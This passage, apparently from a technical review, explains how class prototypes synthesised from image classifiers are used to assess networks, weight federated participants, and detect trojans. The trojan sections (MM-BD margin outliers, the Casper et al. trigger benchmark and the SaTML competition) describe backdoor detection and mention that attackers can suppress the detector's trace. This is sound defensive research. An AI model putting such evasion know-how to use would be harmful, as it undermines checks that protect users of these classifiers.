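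Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) also optimise a batch of images to differ from one another as much as possible while exciting a unit strongly. They argue that the whole set of images a unit responds to is more informative than the one that excites it most. The same argument applies to a class.

### When random starts agree or disagree

The easiest remedy is to repeat the search from new random noise and see whether the pictures differ. The pictures can agree even when the network responds to more than one kind of member. In the example with two kinds, five searches all end at the same kind about 10% of the time. If only one search in ten ends at a particular kind, five searches miss it 59% of the time, and it takes 29 to have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. The share of searches that reach a kind also may not match its share of the class.

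Searches that start from very different images can produce pictures of the same thing. For one hidden unit, Nguyen and colleagues started one search from an image of a white photocopier and another from an image of a truck, and both produced a yellow dog. For the same network's class outputs, different starting images produced distinct pictures.

Disagreement between prototypes of a class is no easier to interpret than agreement. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes six searches that produced different pictures despite starting from the same noise image with the same settings and a fixed random seed. It treats this variation as a useful way to explore what the network has learned about a class. But the network may discard many of the visible differences, such as an object's position. People also cherry-pick pictures, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023),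 so the published ones may not be representative.

Feature vectors can help show what a difference between two prototypes means. If the prototypes look different but have nearly the same feature vector, the classifier probably ignores the difference. If their feature vectors lie close to different clusters of real photographs, the prototypes probably show different kinds of member.

### How many prototypes to use

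A class can also have several means, one per cluster. In the two-cluster example, the member at (4.5, 0.5) is only 0.71 from the mean of its own cluster and 2.83 from the rival mean, so the nearest-mean rule now classifies it correctly. *Dataset Distillation via Vision-Language Category Prototype* (2025) makes one synthetic image per cluster by giving an image generator the cluster's image prototype and a text description.

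The usual measure of how well a set of prototypes $P$ covers the examples is the total distance from each example to its nearest prototype:

$$f(P) = \sum_i \min_{p \in P} d(x_i, p)$$

This quantity cannot determine the number of prototypes, because adding a prototype never increases it and it reaches zero when every example is its own prototype. *Alike Parts* includes two selection algorithms for tree-based classifiers, SM-A, which requires the user to set the number, and A-PETE, which chooses it automatically. Another option is to add prototypes until a nearest-prototype classifier stops improving on new examples, though this may leave too many pictures for people to look through.

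Nguyen and colleagues set the number of clusters to ten by hand and call finding the true number an open problem. With too few clusters, different kinds of member share one average. The researchers suspect this may be why one hidden unit's picture combined a turtle with a scuba diver. They also warn that the largest cluster may be large only because k-means could not divide it. With too many clusters, a single kind starts to be divided by incidental differences. Most of the ten pictures for "fishing reel" are close-ups of a reel, and several of these differ mainly in background color. The activation atlas uses even more groups, with hundreds of local averages.

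### Criticisms

Even a fairly long list of prototypes can miss a rare kind. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, therefore show people criticisms as well, which are real examples that the prototypes represent badly. Their prototypes are real examples too. They choose them by maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets through a kernel $k(x, y)$, a similarity that equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 with distance. For $n$ examples $x_i$ and $m$ prototypes $p_j$,

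$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, p_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(p_i, p_j)$$

The algorithm repeatedly adds the example that most lowers the discrepancy between the prototypes and the class. Suppose nine of ten photographs show a common kind and lie at (4, 0), one shows a rare kind and lies at (0, 4), and the similarity between the two clusters is practically 0. If a share $q$ of the prototypes shows the rare kind, the discrepancy is $2(0.1 - q)^2$. It is 0.02 with two prototypes of the common kind and 0.32 with one of each. Adding a prototype of the rare kind lowers the discrepancy only if it is the sixth or later. Because the prototypes reproduce the proportions of the class, a short list leaves out a kind that makes up a tenth of the class.

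To find criticisms, the method computes for each example its average similarity to the class minus its average similarity to the prototypes:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_j k(x, p_j)$$

A large positive value of $w$ marks a region with too few prototypes, and a large negative value marks one with too many. With one prototype at (4, 0), $w$ is 0.1 for the rare photograph and −0.1 for the common ones. The two kinds tie because the method ranks photographs by the size of $w$, ignoring its sign. When the user asks for two criticisms, the tie is broken by a further term, the logarithm of the determinant of the criticisms' kernel matrix. Two common photographs are identical, so their determinant is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. One of the two criticisms therefore has to be the rare photograph.

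For two dog breeds in ImageNet, the criticisms included a black-and-white photograph, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applies the method to the aeroplanes in CIFAR. The criticisms show planes on white backgrounds or with unusual shapes, which makes it easier to notice that the prototypes are mostly passenger planes in the sky. The survey concludes that the sky is important for the class. That fits the photographs, but to find out whether a classifier relies on the sky, someone would have to test it on the planes with white backgrounds and count the errors.

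Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which people assigned a photograph to one of six related groups, such as types of fox. They were right 87.5% of the time when shown prototypes and criticisms, 75% when shown prototypes alone and 56% when shown all the images. Jitkrittum (2017) points out in slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* that only four people took part. The advantage of adding criticisms is therefore only suggestive.

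The prototypes in the formula for $w$ need not be real examples. With the classifier's feature vectors as $x$ and $p$, the formula can also show which members of a class a set of synthesised prototypes leaves out. However, optimised prototypes often have activations far outside the normal range, so their similarity to every photograph is close to 0. Then $w$ is highest where the photographs are most crowded, and the "criticisms" would be the most ordinary members of the class. Scaling all the feature vectors to the same length first would reduce this problem.

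## Measuring a classifier from its prototypes

Once every class has a prototype, researchers can combine the prototypes' activations into a single number for the whole classifier. In 2023 Dean and Sarkar proposed two such numbers for users who have a network's weights but no test data. Other researchers take similar measurements class by class, for example to compare networks trained on different private data or to look for trojans.

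### Activation profiles

Dean and Sarkar began by plotting the activations of the 512 feature units for one CIFAR-100 class. They sorted the units by their activation on the class's prototype and marked the range of activations that covered the middle half of the class's training images. They did this for two ResNet18 networks, each trained for 100 epochs, or passes through its training data. One had trained on the full dataset and the other on a small part of it. Both classified all their own training images correctly, but the first had 17% higher test accuracy.

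In both networks, the prototype's most active units exceeded the training range, but many more did so in the better network. That network's profile also had a sharper bend, with a fairly small group of units strongly active and the rest low for both the prototype and the training images. Dean and Sarkar saw the same pattern in other classes.

They predicted from these plots that, in a more accurate network, the prototypes of different classes would share fewer active units and each prototype would be further from the nearest image that the network classifies differently.

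### Similarity between prototypes

The first measure, $M_g$, is the average dissimilarity of the prototypes in feature space. If $x_a$ is the prototype input for class $a$, then

$$M_g = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{a=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{K}\frac{g(x_a)\cdot g(x_b)}{\|g(x_a)\|\,\|g(x_b)\|}$$

Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors. ResNet18's features are never negative, so the cosines and $M_g$ lie between 0 and 1.

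Suppose the searches for the cat, dog and truck classes end at inputs with the feature vectors (10, 0), (8, 6) and (0, 10). The cosines are 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.6 for dog and truck, and 0 for cat and truck. The double sum includes each of these twice, along with each prototype's similarity to itself, which is always 1. The total is 5.8, so the average of the nine entries is 0.644 and $M_g$ is 0.356.

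Because of the self-similarities, $M_g$ cannot exceed $1 - 1/K$, even if no two prototypes share an active unit. The limit is 0.5 for two classes and 0.9 for ten. Dean and Sarkar suggest that a well-trained network should score 0.8 or more, which is impossible for a classifier with fewer than five classes.

The formula can also be simplified. The double sum is the squared length of the sum of the unit-length feature vectors, so

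$$M_g = 1 - \|\bar u\|^2$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of those vectors. $M_g$ therefore depends only on what the prototypes have in common as a group, and this need not affect the classifier's decisions. Suppose the network has a third feature that equals 10 for every input and that the head ignores. Every decision stays the same, but $M_g$ falls from 0.356 to 0.178.

A single pair of confused classes, however, hardly changes the average. With 100 classes, raising one pair's cosine from 0.18 to 0.98 lowers $M_g$ by only 0.00016, even if the network can barely tell the two classes apart. Each class is easily confused with only a few others, so most pairs in the average are ones a network is unlikely to confuse.

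### Distance to the nearest misclassified image

For the second measure, $M_{adv}$, Dean and Sarkar look for the smallest change to each prototype that makes the network give a different answer. They use DeepFool, an algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced in a paper of that name. If the logits are linear functions of the input, the distance from an input of class $c$ to the boundary with class $k$ is

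$$\frac{|z_c - z_k|}{\|\nabla z_c - \nabla z_k\|}$$

If we treat the two features in the example as pixels, the dog prototype (8, 6) has logits of 2 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 4 for "truck". It is 1.41 from the boundary with "truck" and 1.79 from the boundary with "cat". The shortest way to change the classifier's answer is to move the prototype just past (7, 7), where "dog" and "truck" tie.

Real networks are not linear, so DeepFool works in steps:

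1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. Use the formula to estimate which boundary is nearest.
3. Move the image to where that boundary would be if the network were linear.
4. Repeat until the network's answer changes.

The algorithm also enlarges the total change by 2%, because the search often stops exactly on the boundary. Each step considers only the boundary that looks nearest at that moment, so the algorithm may miss the smallest possible change.

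If $x'_k$ is the image that DeepFool finds from the prototype of class $k$, then

$$M_{adv} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{g(x_k)\cdot g(x'_k)}{\|g(x_k)\|\,\|g(x'_k)\|}$$

The three prototypes in the example reach a boundary at (8, 4), (7, 7) and (5, 5). The cosines are 0.894, 0.990 and 0.707, so $M_{adv}$ is 0.136.

Dean and Sarkar chose the cosine because the overall strength of the activations can vary between classes. But the cosine does not reflect everything they had noticed in the profiles. A cat prototype at (20, 0) would be twice as far from the boundary as one at (10, 0), but it would cross the boundary at (16, 8), which gives the same cosine. They also assume that an image close to the prototype in pixels is close to it in features.

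It is also unclear whether inputs lie further from a boundary in better networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this distance from real test images, as a change in pixel values relative to the size of the image. On ImageNet, GoogLeNet made fewer errors than CaffeNet (31.3% against 42.6%), but an average change of 0.19% was enough to fool it, compared with 0.27% for CaffeNet. The more accurate of two CIFAR-10 networks was also easier to fool, but the more accurate of two networks trained on handwritten digits was harder to fool.

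### One training run per dataset

To test the two measures, Dean and Sarkar trained a separate ResNet18 on each of three datasets for 700 epochs. They started each network with 25% of the training images and added more after every 100 epochs until it had all of them. At the end of each stage, they measured the test accuracy and made five sets of prototypes from different random starts. The table gives the accuracy, $M_g$ and $M_{adv}$, with both measures averaged over the five sets.

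| Share of training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86.6%, 0.783, 0.323 | 55.6%, 0.707, 0.306 | 40.8%, 0.709, 0.307 |
| 40% | 88.5%, 0.794, 0.293 | 59.6%, 0.717, 0.317 | 44.2%, 0.727, 0.308 |
| 60% | 90.6%, 0.812, 0.334 | 64.7%, 0.738, 0.342 | 47.6%, 0.750, 0.327 |
| 70% | 91.7%, 0.822, 0.351 | 66.4%, 0.762, 0.372 | 49.0%, 0.790, 0.376 |
| 80% | 92.5%, 0.823, 0.391 | 68.4%, 0.786, 0.396 | 50.9%, 0.816, 0.429 |
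| 90% | 93.4%, 0.826, 0.371 | 70.6%, 0.796, 0.401 | 52.4%, 0.829, 0.459 |
| 100% | 94.0%, 0.829, 0.372 | 72.3%, 0.811, 0.426 | 53.1%, 0.845, 0.495 |

The correlation between $M_g$ and test accuracy was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. For $M_{adv}$ it was 0.82 on CIFAR-10, 0.97 on CIFAR-100 and 0.91 on Tiny ImageNet.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because accuracy rose at every stage, and anything else that rises steadily during training will correlate with it. The stage number, from 1 to 7, correlates with accuracy at 0.97 or 0.98 on each dataset, and the share of training data correlates with it at 0.99 or higher. Training time and the amount of data also grew together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects on $M_g$. A better test would train many networks separately and vary training time and the amount of data independently.

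$M_{adv}$ follows accuracy less consistently. On CIFAR-10 it peaked when the network was trained on 80% of the data, so choosing the version with the highest $M_{adv}$ among the seven would not give the most accurate one. On Tiny ImageNet it hardly changed between the first two stages, although accuracy rose by 3.4 points. Dean and Sarkar attribute this to a network with little data relying on a larger and noisier group of features for each class.

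They also recommend $M_{adv}$ to users who care more about resistance to adversarial attacks than about accuracy. But they compared it only with ordinary test accuracy and left adversarially trained networks for later work. They note that, with a fixed amount of data, making a network more robust lowers its accuracy. A measure that follows accuracy could therefore rank a less robust network higher.

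### Comparing different tasks and different networks

Removing the self-similarities from $M_g$ gives the mean similarity between different classes:

$$\bar s = \frac{K(1 - M_g) - 1}{K - 1}$$

The next table applies this to the three finished networks.

| Dataset | Classes | Test accuracy | $M_g$ | Highest possible $M_g$ | Mean similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.0% | 0.829 | 0.900 | 0.08 |
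| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 72.3% | 0.811 | 0.990 | 0.18 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 53.1% | 0.845 | 0.995 | 0.15 |

The least accurate network has the highest $M_g$. The correction ranks CIFAR-10 first, as its accuracy would suggest, but still ranks Tiny ImageNet above CIFAR-100. It does not change the correlations within a dataset, because it rescales every value in the same way. A fixed threshold has the same problem, since the CIFAR-10 network falls short of 0.8 despite its 88.5% accuracy, while the Tiny ImageNet network passes with an accuracy of 50.9%.

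Dean and Sarkar have in mind a user who would usually compare networks that different people built for the same task. The closest evidence on such comparisons is in their 2024 paper, although it covers class means and not prototype inputs. They trained ResNets with several loss functions, each on 12 random subsets of the training data, and reported the average of $D_k^2$, the square of the class separation defined earlier, which does not include self-similarity.

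On CIFAR-100, networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights had an average $D_k^2$ of 0.251 on their training images. Squentropy, a loss that also pushes the logits of the wrong classes towards zero, raised it to 0.917. Both groups were 66.1% accurate. The paper also reports results on STL-10, another photograph dataset. Among the STL-10 networks trained without the weight penalty, those trained with squentropy had the most widely separated class means (0.417) and the lowest accuracy (57.6%), while the most accurate, at 63.8%, had the least separated means (0.024).

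Class separation is therefore a poor way to choose between networks trained with different losses. Optimised prototypes might do better, but Dean and Sarkar's single runs give no evidence that they would.

### Measures that use only the weights

*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020) proposed a method for judging a trained classifier without test data, although Dean and Sarkar wrote in 2023 that they knew of no existing method for doing this. Methods like the 2020 one analyse the weights directly, so they do not need prototypes.

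Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, score a network using only its head. The score depends on the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, where the columns of $W$ are the class weight vectors. In its simplest form, it is a constant plus half the logarithm of the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. Lower scores are meant to indicate better networks.

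For two classes with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), both eigenvalues are 1, so the logarithm is 0. If the second vector is (0.8, 0.6) instead, the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. Their arithmetic mean is 1 and their geometric mean is 0.6, which adds 0.26 to the score. The best score thus requires weight vectors of equal length at right angles, much as $M_g$ is highest when the prototypes' feature vectors are at right angles.

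Across many ImageNet networks with different designs, the rank correlation between this score and accuracy was −0.71. This is weaker than Dean and Sarkar's 0.97, but the test was much harder because the networks differed in far more than their stage of training.

Wilson and colleagues found no correlation for vision transformers, or for networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) just before the head. When they followed individual image classifiers through training, the score tracked the test error closely only if they set one of the score's parameters from the epoch with the lowest test error, and finding that epoch requires test data.

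Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, shows how much such results can depend on what varies between the networks. He trained small networks on handwritten digits and computed the tail index of the eigenvalues of one layer's weights. When the networks differed only in how many training labels he had replaced at random, the index explained 98.4% of the variation in test accuracy. When the labels were clean and he varied the width, depth, learning rate and weight penalty across 180 combinations, it explained 16.7%. The overall size of the weights explained slightly more, 21.9%. Part of the drop is due to the narrow range of accuracies in the second experiment, from 91.1% to 98.6%. Still, Dean and Sarkar tested only one kind of variation, and their correlation could be much weaker under another.

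### Comparing participants in shared training

Prototype measurements are more useful when the networks being compared are alike in most other respects. This is the case in federated learning, where several parties, such as hospitals, each train a copy of the same network on their own data. A server then averages the copies' weights into a shared network without access to the data. Whoever runs the server has to decide how much each copy counts in the average, and may not want to rely on what participants report about themselves.

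Ukaye and colleagues make this decision by maximising logits. Their method, CELM, works as follows in each round of training:

1. For every participant $i$ and class $c$, optimise an input to raise the class's logit in that participant's network, and record the final logit $\tilde q_{i,c}$.
2. Do the same for every class in the previous round's shared network, and average the results to get a baseline $b$.
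3. Subtract the baseline and set negative results to zero: $q_{i,c} = \max(0,\ \tilde q_{i,c} - b)$.
4. Divide by the total for the class, so that the participants' shares of each class add up to 1: $r_{i,c} = q_{i,c} / \sum_j q_{j,c}$.
5. Average each participant's shares over all classes to get its weight, and smooth the result by averaging it with the weight from the round before.

Suppose there are three participants, a common class and a rare one, and the baseline is 4:

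| Participant | Final logits (common, rare) | After subtraction | Share of each class | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 3 | 6, 0 | 0.6, 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 8, 4 | 4, 0 | 0.4, 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 3, 7 | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |

C receives half the total weight because it is the only one with evidence for the rare class. If the server added up the numbers after subtraction, its weight would be 3/13, or 0.23.

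The server takes these measurements only in the first 5% of rounds and then keeps the weights fixed. Later, every participant starts each round from a shared network that has already learned all the classes, so the logits no longer show who contributed what. During the first rounds, participants also keep their own heads, which preserves more of the differences between them.

The largest improvement was on FedISIC, a medical image dataset that comes already divided among six participants. CELM reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 70.18%, compared with 62.60% for the next best method, CFFL, which, unlike CELM, uses validation data. CFFL's results varied by 6.34 points between repetitions. Equal weighting, at 61.25%, and another data-free method, at 62.31%, varied by less than 0.2 points, so CELM's lead over these two is much larger than their variation.

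In other experiments, Ukaye and colleagues gave some participants rare classes that the others mostly lacked. On the rare classes of FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, the shared network was 90.77% accurate with CELM and 82.99% accurate with the next best contribution-estimation method. On those of CIFAR-10, the figures were 61.21% and 44.69%. With a method that rewards participants for resembling the average, accuracy on the rare classes was zero for both datasets.

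CELM's advantage depends on how unevenly the data are distributed across participants. When every participant had a similar mixture of CIFAR-10 classes, CELM's accuracy was 76.15%, slightly below the 76.76% for equal weighting. On a dataset with 47 classes, CELM was best in three of five settings, but never by more than 0.25 points.

The maximised logits also give an estimate of which classes each participant holds. Ukaye and colleagues compared these estimates with the true class distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. On FedISIC the divergence was 0.265, against 0.535 for a guess that all classes are equally common. In the most uneven CIFAR-10 setting it was 0.145, against 0.646. These results show that a maximised logit carries information about the training data, even though the optimised images look nothing like the class. However,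 a uniform guess is easy to beat when the data are this uneven.

Ukaye and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated network, one whose confidence doesn't match its accuracy, can distort the comparison. Raw logits are also ambiguous, as Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out, because adding the same number to all of a network's logits doesn't change its predictions. If participant B's network adds 5 to both of its logits, B's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.61 and C's falls from 0.5 to 0.19. In honest training, the common starting point probably limits such differences, but a participant who wanted more influence could create them deliberately. CELM does not claim to protect against participants who cheat.

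### Similar, forgotten and planted classes

An average such as $M_g$ discards information about which classes a network treats as similar. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) keeps this information in a table of class similarities, computed from a trained network's parameters without any data. The similarities looked sensible for a CIFAR-10 network. The method uses each row of the table to model the probabilities the network would give to real members of that class, then synthesises inputs that produce matching probabilities. Such a table could predict which classes a network confuses, but testing that would require counting the network's errors on labelled examples.

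Maximised outputs can also show that a class is missing. In machine unlearning, a developer alters a trained network to remove what it learned from certain data, for instance after a deletion request. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, show that an outsider may be able to tell which class the developer removed. They optimise one input per class on the altered network, by gradient or, when they see only its outputs, by evolutionary search. The probabilities for the removed class's input differ clearly from those for the other inputs. A simple threshold or entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, can then identify the class. They report success against five unlearning algorithms on four datasets of small images.

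A network that produces an abnormal prototype for a class may still retain some of what it learned about that class. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tests this with inputs the network is uncertain about, since these should lie near its decision boundaries. It labels them as the forgotten class and briefly trains the network on them. If the network then recognises real members of the class again, it had retained some of what it learned. Comparison with a network that never saw the class is important because that network might also learn something about the class from the same training.

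A class can also stand out because its output goes unusually high. A trojan makes a classifier give one chosen answer whenever a trigger is present, and Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, found that this tends to leave a trace in the logits of the chosen class. For each class $t$, they search from several random starts for the input with the largest margin,

$$\max_x \left[z_t(x) - \max_{k \neq t} z_k(x)\right]$$

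and then check whether any class's margin is an outlier. If four classes have maximum margins between 19 and 22 and a fifth reaches 60, the fifth is the likely target of a trojan. The search requires no clean images and no guess about what the trigger looks like, but the trace appears only if the trojan works reliably. An attacker who controls the training and knows about the test can also try to keep the margin down, at a considerable cost in computation.

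The margin is a difference between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit does not change it. CELM could therefore avoid part of its calibration problem by maximising margins, although doubling all the logits would still double the margins.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) extends the MM-BD search with a penalty that uses clean examples, which the original method could not do. The penalty significantly improved trojan detection.

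## What people learn by looking at prototypes

Most people who make prototypes look at them, although the margin test for trojans, $M_g$ and $M_{adv}$ don't require it. They hope to notice something that no score captures, such as the object that triggers a trojan, and use it to predict how the classifier will behave. Researchers can check these predictions by counting how often they come true.

### Graduation photographs

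Tagade and Rumbelow compared the prototypes of two related ImageNet classes, which they made from a ResNet-18 with their Prototype Generation method. The prototype for "academic gown" prominently shows a light-skinned face. The one for "mortarboard", the flat square cap that graduates wear, shows only a faint face. They therefore predicted that the classifier would recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned people than on darker-skinned people, and that it would tend to mistake a mortarboard for a gown if the photograph also contained a face.

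To test the predictions, the researchers collected 50 photographs from the internet for each skin-tone group and tried to keep the groups similar in image quality, setting and size. They also made sure the mortarboard photographs with faces contained no gowns.

| Photographs | Correctly classified | Average probability of "academic gown" | Average probability of "mortarboard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gown, lighter-skinned wearer | 72.5% | 0.62 | |
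| Gown, darker-skinned wearer | 60% | 0.54 | |
| Mortarboard without a face | 92.3% | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Mortarboard with a face | 70.5% | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Both differences are in the predicted direction, but the evidence on skin tone is weak. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the accuracies on two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ photographs, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

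With 50 photographs per group, the standard error of the gap is 9.4 percentage points, so the gap of 12.5 points is only about 1.3 standard errors. Even if the classifier were equally accurate on both groups, a gap at least this large would appear about 18% of the time in samples of this size. A study would need roughly 220 photographs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 12.5 points.

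The percentages also do not fit the stated sample size, because 72.5% of 50 photographs is 36.25. Both figures would be possible with 40 per group (29 and 24 correct), which would make the gap 1.2 standard errors.

The evidence on mortarboards is stronger. The paper does not give the number of photographs, but a result of 70.5% requires at least 44 and a result of 92.3% requires at least 13. Even with groups that small, the gap would be about 2.2 standard errors.

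The probability of "academic gown" rose by 0.20, while the total for the 998 classes other than the cap and the gown fell from 0.18 to 0.08. This also helps to rule out a general loss of certainty, which should have spread the probability over many classes. Such a loss might occur because a cap on someone's head usually takes up less of the picture than a cap photographed alone. The photographs do not show whether the face or another part of the person, such as the neck and shoulders, causes the shift toward "academic gown". Pasting faces into photographs of caps would test the effect of the face separately, much as Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball onto photographs of whales.

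Two predictions cannot show how often a hunch based on a prototype is wrong. Tagade and Rumbelow chose the two classes themselves, and they do not report how many other prototypes they examined or how many ideas they dropped. It is also unclear how much the prototypes helped. When Tagade and Rumbelow looked through the ImageNet training photographs, they found that lighter-skinned people were over-represented, as predicted, but someone familiar with photographs from the web might have guessed this from the class name alone. In a fair test, some people would make predictions after seeing prototypes, others would make them from class names only, and the researchers would check them all.

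A method that often gives false leads can still be useful if they are easy to check. Here, a few dozen photographs per group supported one prediction but did not settle the other.

### Trojans with a known trigger

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary classifier's faults, so it is hard to say what a prototype failed to reveal. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by using a ResNet-50 with 12 trojans whose triggers were known. Four triggers were small pictures, such as a smiley face, that could appear anywhere in a photograph. Four were styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, that changed the look of the whole image. The last four were ordinary objects: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. For example, a fork in a photograph could make the network label the photograph "cicada".

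They tested nine methods that synthesise images or find image patches without any examples of the trigger. For each trojan, a method produced 100 images, and the researchers kept the ten with the best loss. A separate group of 100 people for each method saw these ten images and had to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another group saw the images from all nine methods together.

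Two of the methods make ordinary class prototypes by maximising the logit of the trojan's target class. One searches over frequencies, as in *Feature Visualization*. The other generates the image with a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. Casper and colleagues also used both techniques to visualise the ten hidden units that most affected the target class.

The most successful single method adjusts the internal activations of an image generator until it produces a patch that makes the classifier give the target class when added to unrelated photographs. This method does not make class prototypes. The table shows how often people chose the correct trigger, averaged over the trojans of each type.

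| Images shown | Small pictures | Styles | Objects | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class prototypes, frequency search | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Class prototypes, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Hidden units, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Patches from an adjusted generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Whether a class prototype helped people find the trigger depended on how the search represented the image. People who saw prototypes from the frequency search did no better than chance, while prototypes from the other search often revealed the trigger, even though both kinds maximised the same logit in the same network. A prototype that shows no sign of a flaw is therefore poor evidence that the classifier has none.

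Class prototypes also worked better than pictures of hidden units (37% versus 24% with the CPPN). Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through a pattern of activity across many units, and that pictures of individual units add distracting features. Their explanation supports using class prototypes, because a class's logit combines the evidence from all the units.

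The averages combine very different results for individual triggers. With the CPPN prototypes, 97% of people identified the smiley face and 83% the fork, but only 4% identified the donut and 1% a strawberry. Each figure has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, so the pictures really did reveal some triggers better than others.

None of the methods revealed the styles. People who saw the images from all nine methods identified the styles correctly only 8% of the time, which is below chance, so the images may have misled them. The elephant-skin style trojan worked on every test image, whereas the fork trojan worked on only 31%, so how reliably a feature changes the classifier's answer does not determine how visible it is in a prototype.

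Even 49% overstates how often the images revealed a trigger, because some of the correct answers were guesses. If people either recognised the trigger or chose at random, 49% correct would mean they recognised it about 42% of the time. They also chose from options that included the correct answer, while someone examining an unfamiliar classifier has to think of it unaided. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so ordinary faults may be much harder to find.

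Synthesised images can reveal flaws that methods based on existing photographs cannot. If a trigger does not appear in the available photographs, no heatmap of them will mark it. Casper and colleagues also tested 16 heatmap methods on images that did contain a trigger, measuring how well each heatmap matched the trigger's location. Most struggled to do better than a simple edge detector.

### Prototype Generation in a competition

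The benchmark became a public competition at the machine learning conference SaTML in 2024. Entrants had to produce ten images or captions for each of the 12 trojans, and the organisers again surveyed 100 people. The target to beat was 49%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries, including one from Tagade and Rumbelow that used Prototype Generation. An entry by Yun and colleagues, which trained an image generator to make patches, set a new record. The organisers' results page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, lists Prototype Generation last of the four, apparently in order of score.

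Tagade and Rumbelow's method did better in a second challenge, in which entrants could use any method to name four secret triggers, all natural objects. They correctly named the spoon, the carrot and the chair, but guessed "Christmas tree" where the answer was "potted plant". Three out of four is a good result because entrants had no list of options, and random guesses would almost never succeed. The trigger they missed was the most reliable of the four, working on 40% of test images, while the chair trigger worked on 17.6%.

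In the survey, strangers looked at ten pictures and chose an answer, while in the challenge, the method's developers could examine its output as closely as they wanted. A prototype may contain enough information for an expert who knows how the method behaves, yet mean little to anyone else.

Tagade and Rumbelow also had to change the method for the competition, after finding that maximising the logit tended to hide subtler features, including trojans, behind the stronger natural features of the class. They replaced the logit with an objective based on cosine similarity and added a reward for variety among the images, but the stronger features still dominated many of them. They expect that finding trojans reliably would take larger batches of images and careful tuning of that reward, which could make the method hard to use on a large scale.

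A small example shows why this happens. Suppose the logit for "cicada" is $3w + f$, where $w$ is the strength of insect wings in the image and $f$ is the strength of a fork. Among inputs with $w^2 + f^2 = 1$, the logit is highest at about $w = 0.95$ and $f = 0.32$. The prototype is mostly wings, with a faint fork that a viewer could easily overlook. If the search also has to avoid anything that looks like a cicada, $w$ must be 0 and the prototype shows only a fork.

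The other three entries described in the report by Casper and colleagues all used some comparison of this kind. Yun and colleagues penalised patches that resembled the target class. Moore and colleagues did the same, then used an image generator to turn a rough estimate of the trigger into a realistic picture. Nicolson's entry, TextCAVs, ranks words instead of making pictures, based on how much more sensitive the trojaned network is to each word than a clean network trained on the same classes. Nicolson named all four secret triggers, as did Yun and colleagues, while Moore and colleagues named three.

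An ordinary class prototype includes everything that raises the class's logit, expected or not. Someone looking for a fault wants to see only the unexpected features, so they have to mentally subtract the class's normal appearance. The successful entries automated much of this subtraction. Their approach is harder to apply when nobody knows which parts of a class's appearance are legitimate. For instance, if a classifier relies on water to recognise boats, penalising resemblance to typical boat photographs could also remove the water from the prototype.

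Pictures that are easy to recognise also score higher in the survey. Prototype Generation deliberately makes only weak assumptions about real images, which may have put it at a disadvantage, so a low score does not show that its prototypes were unfaithful to the network.

### Synthetic images compared with photographs

Neither the case study nor the trojan surveys tested whether people would have learned as much from ordinary photographs. Two controlled experiments did, although they used images of hidden units rather than class prototypes.

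In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied feature channels in InceptionV1. In each trial, participants saw nine reference images that activated one channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then had to choose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. The reference images were either synthetic images made with the frequency search from *Feature Visualization* or photographs from ImageNet.

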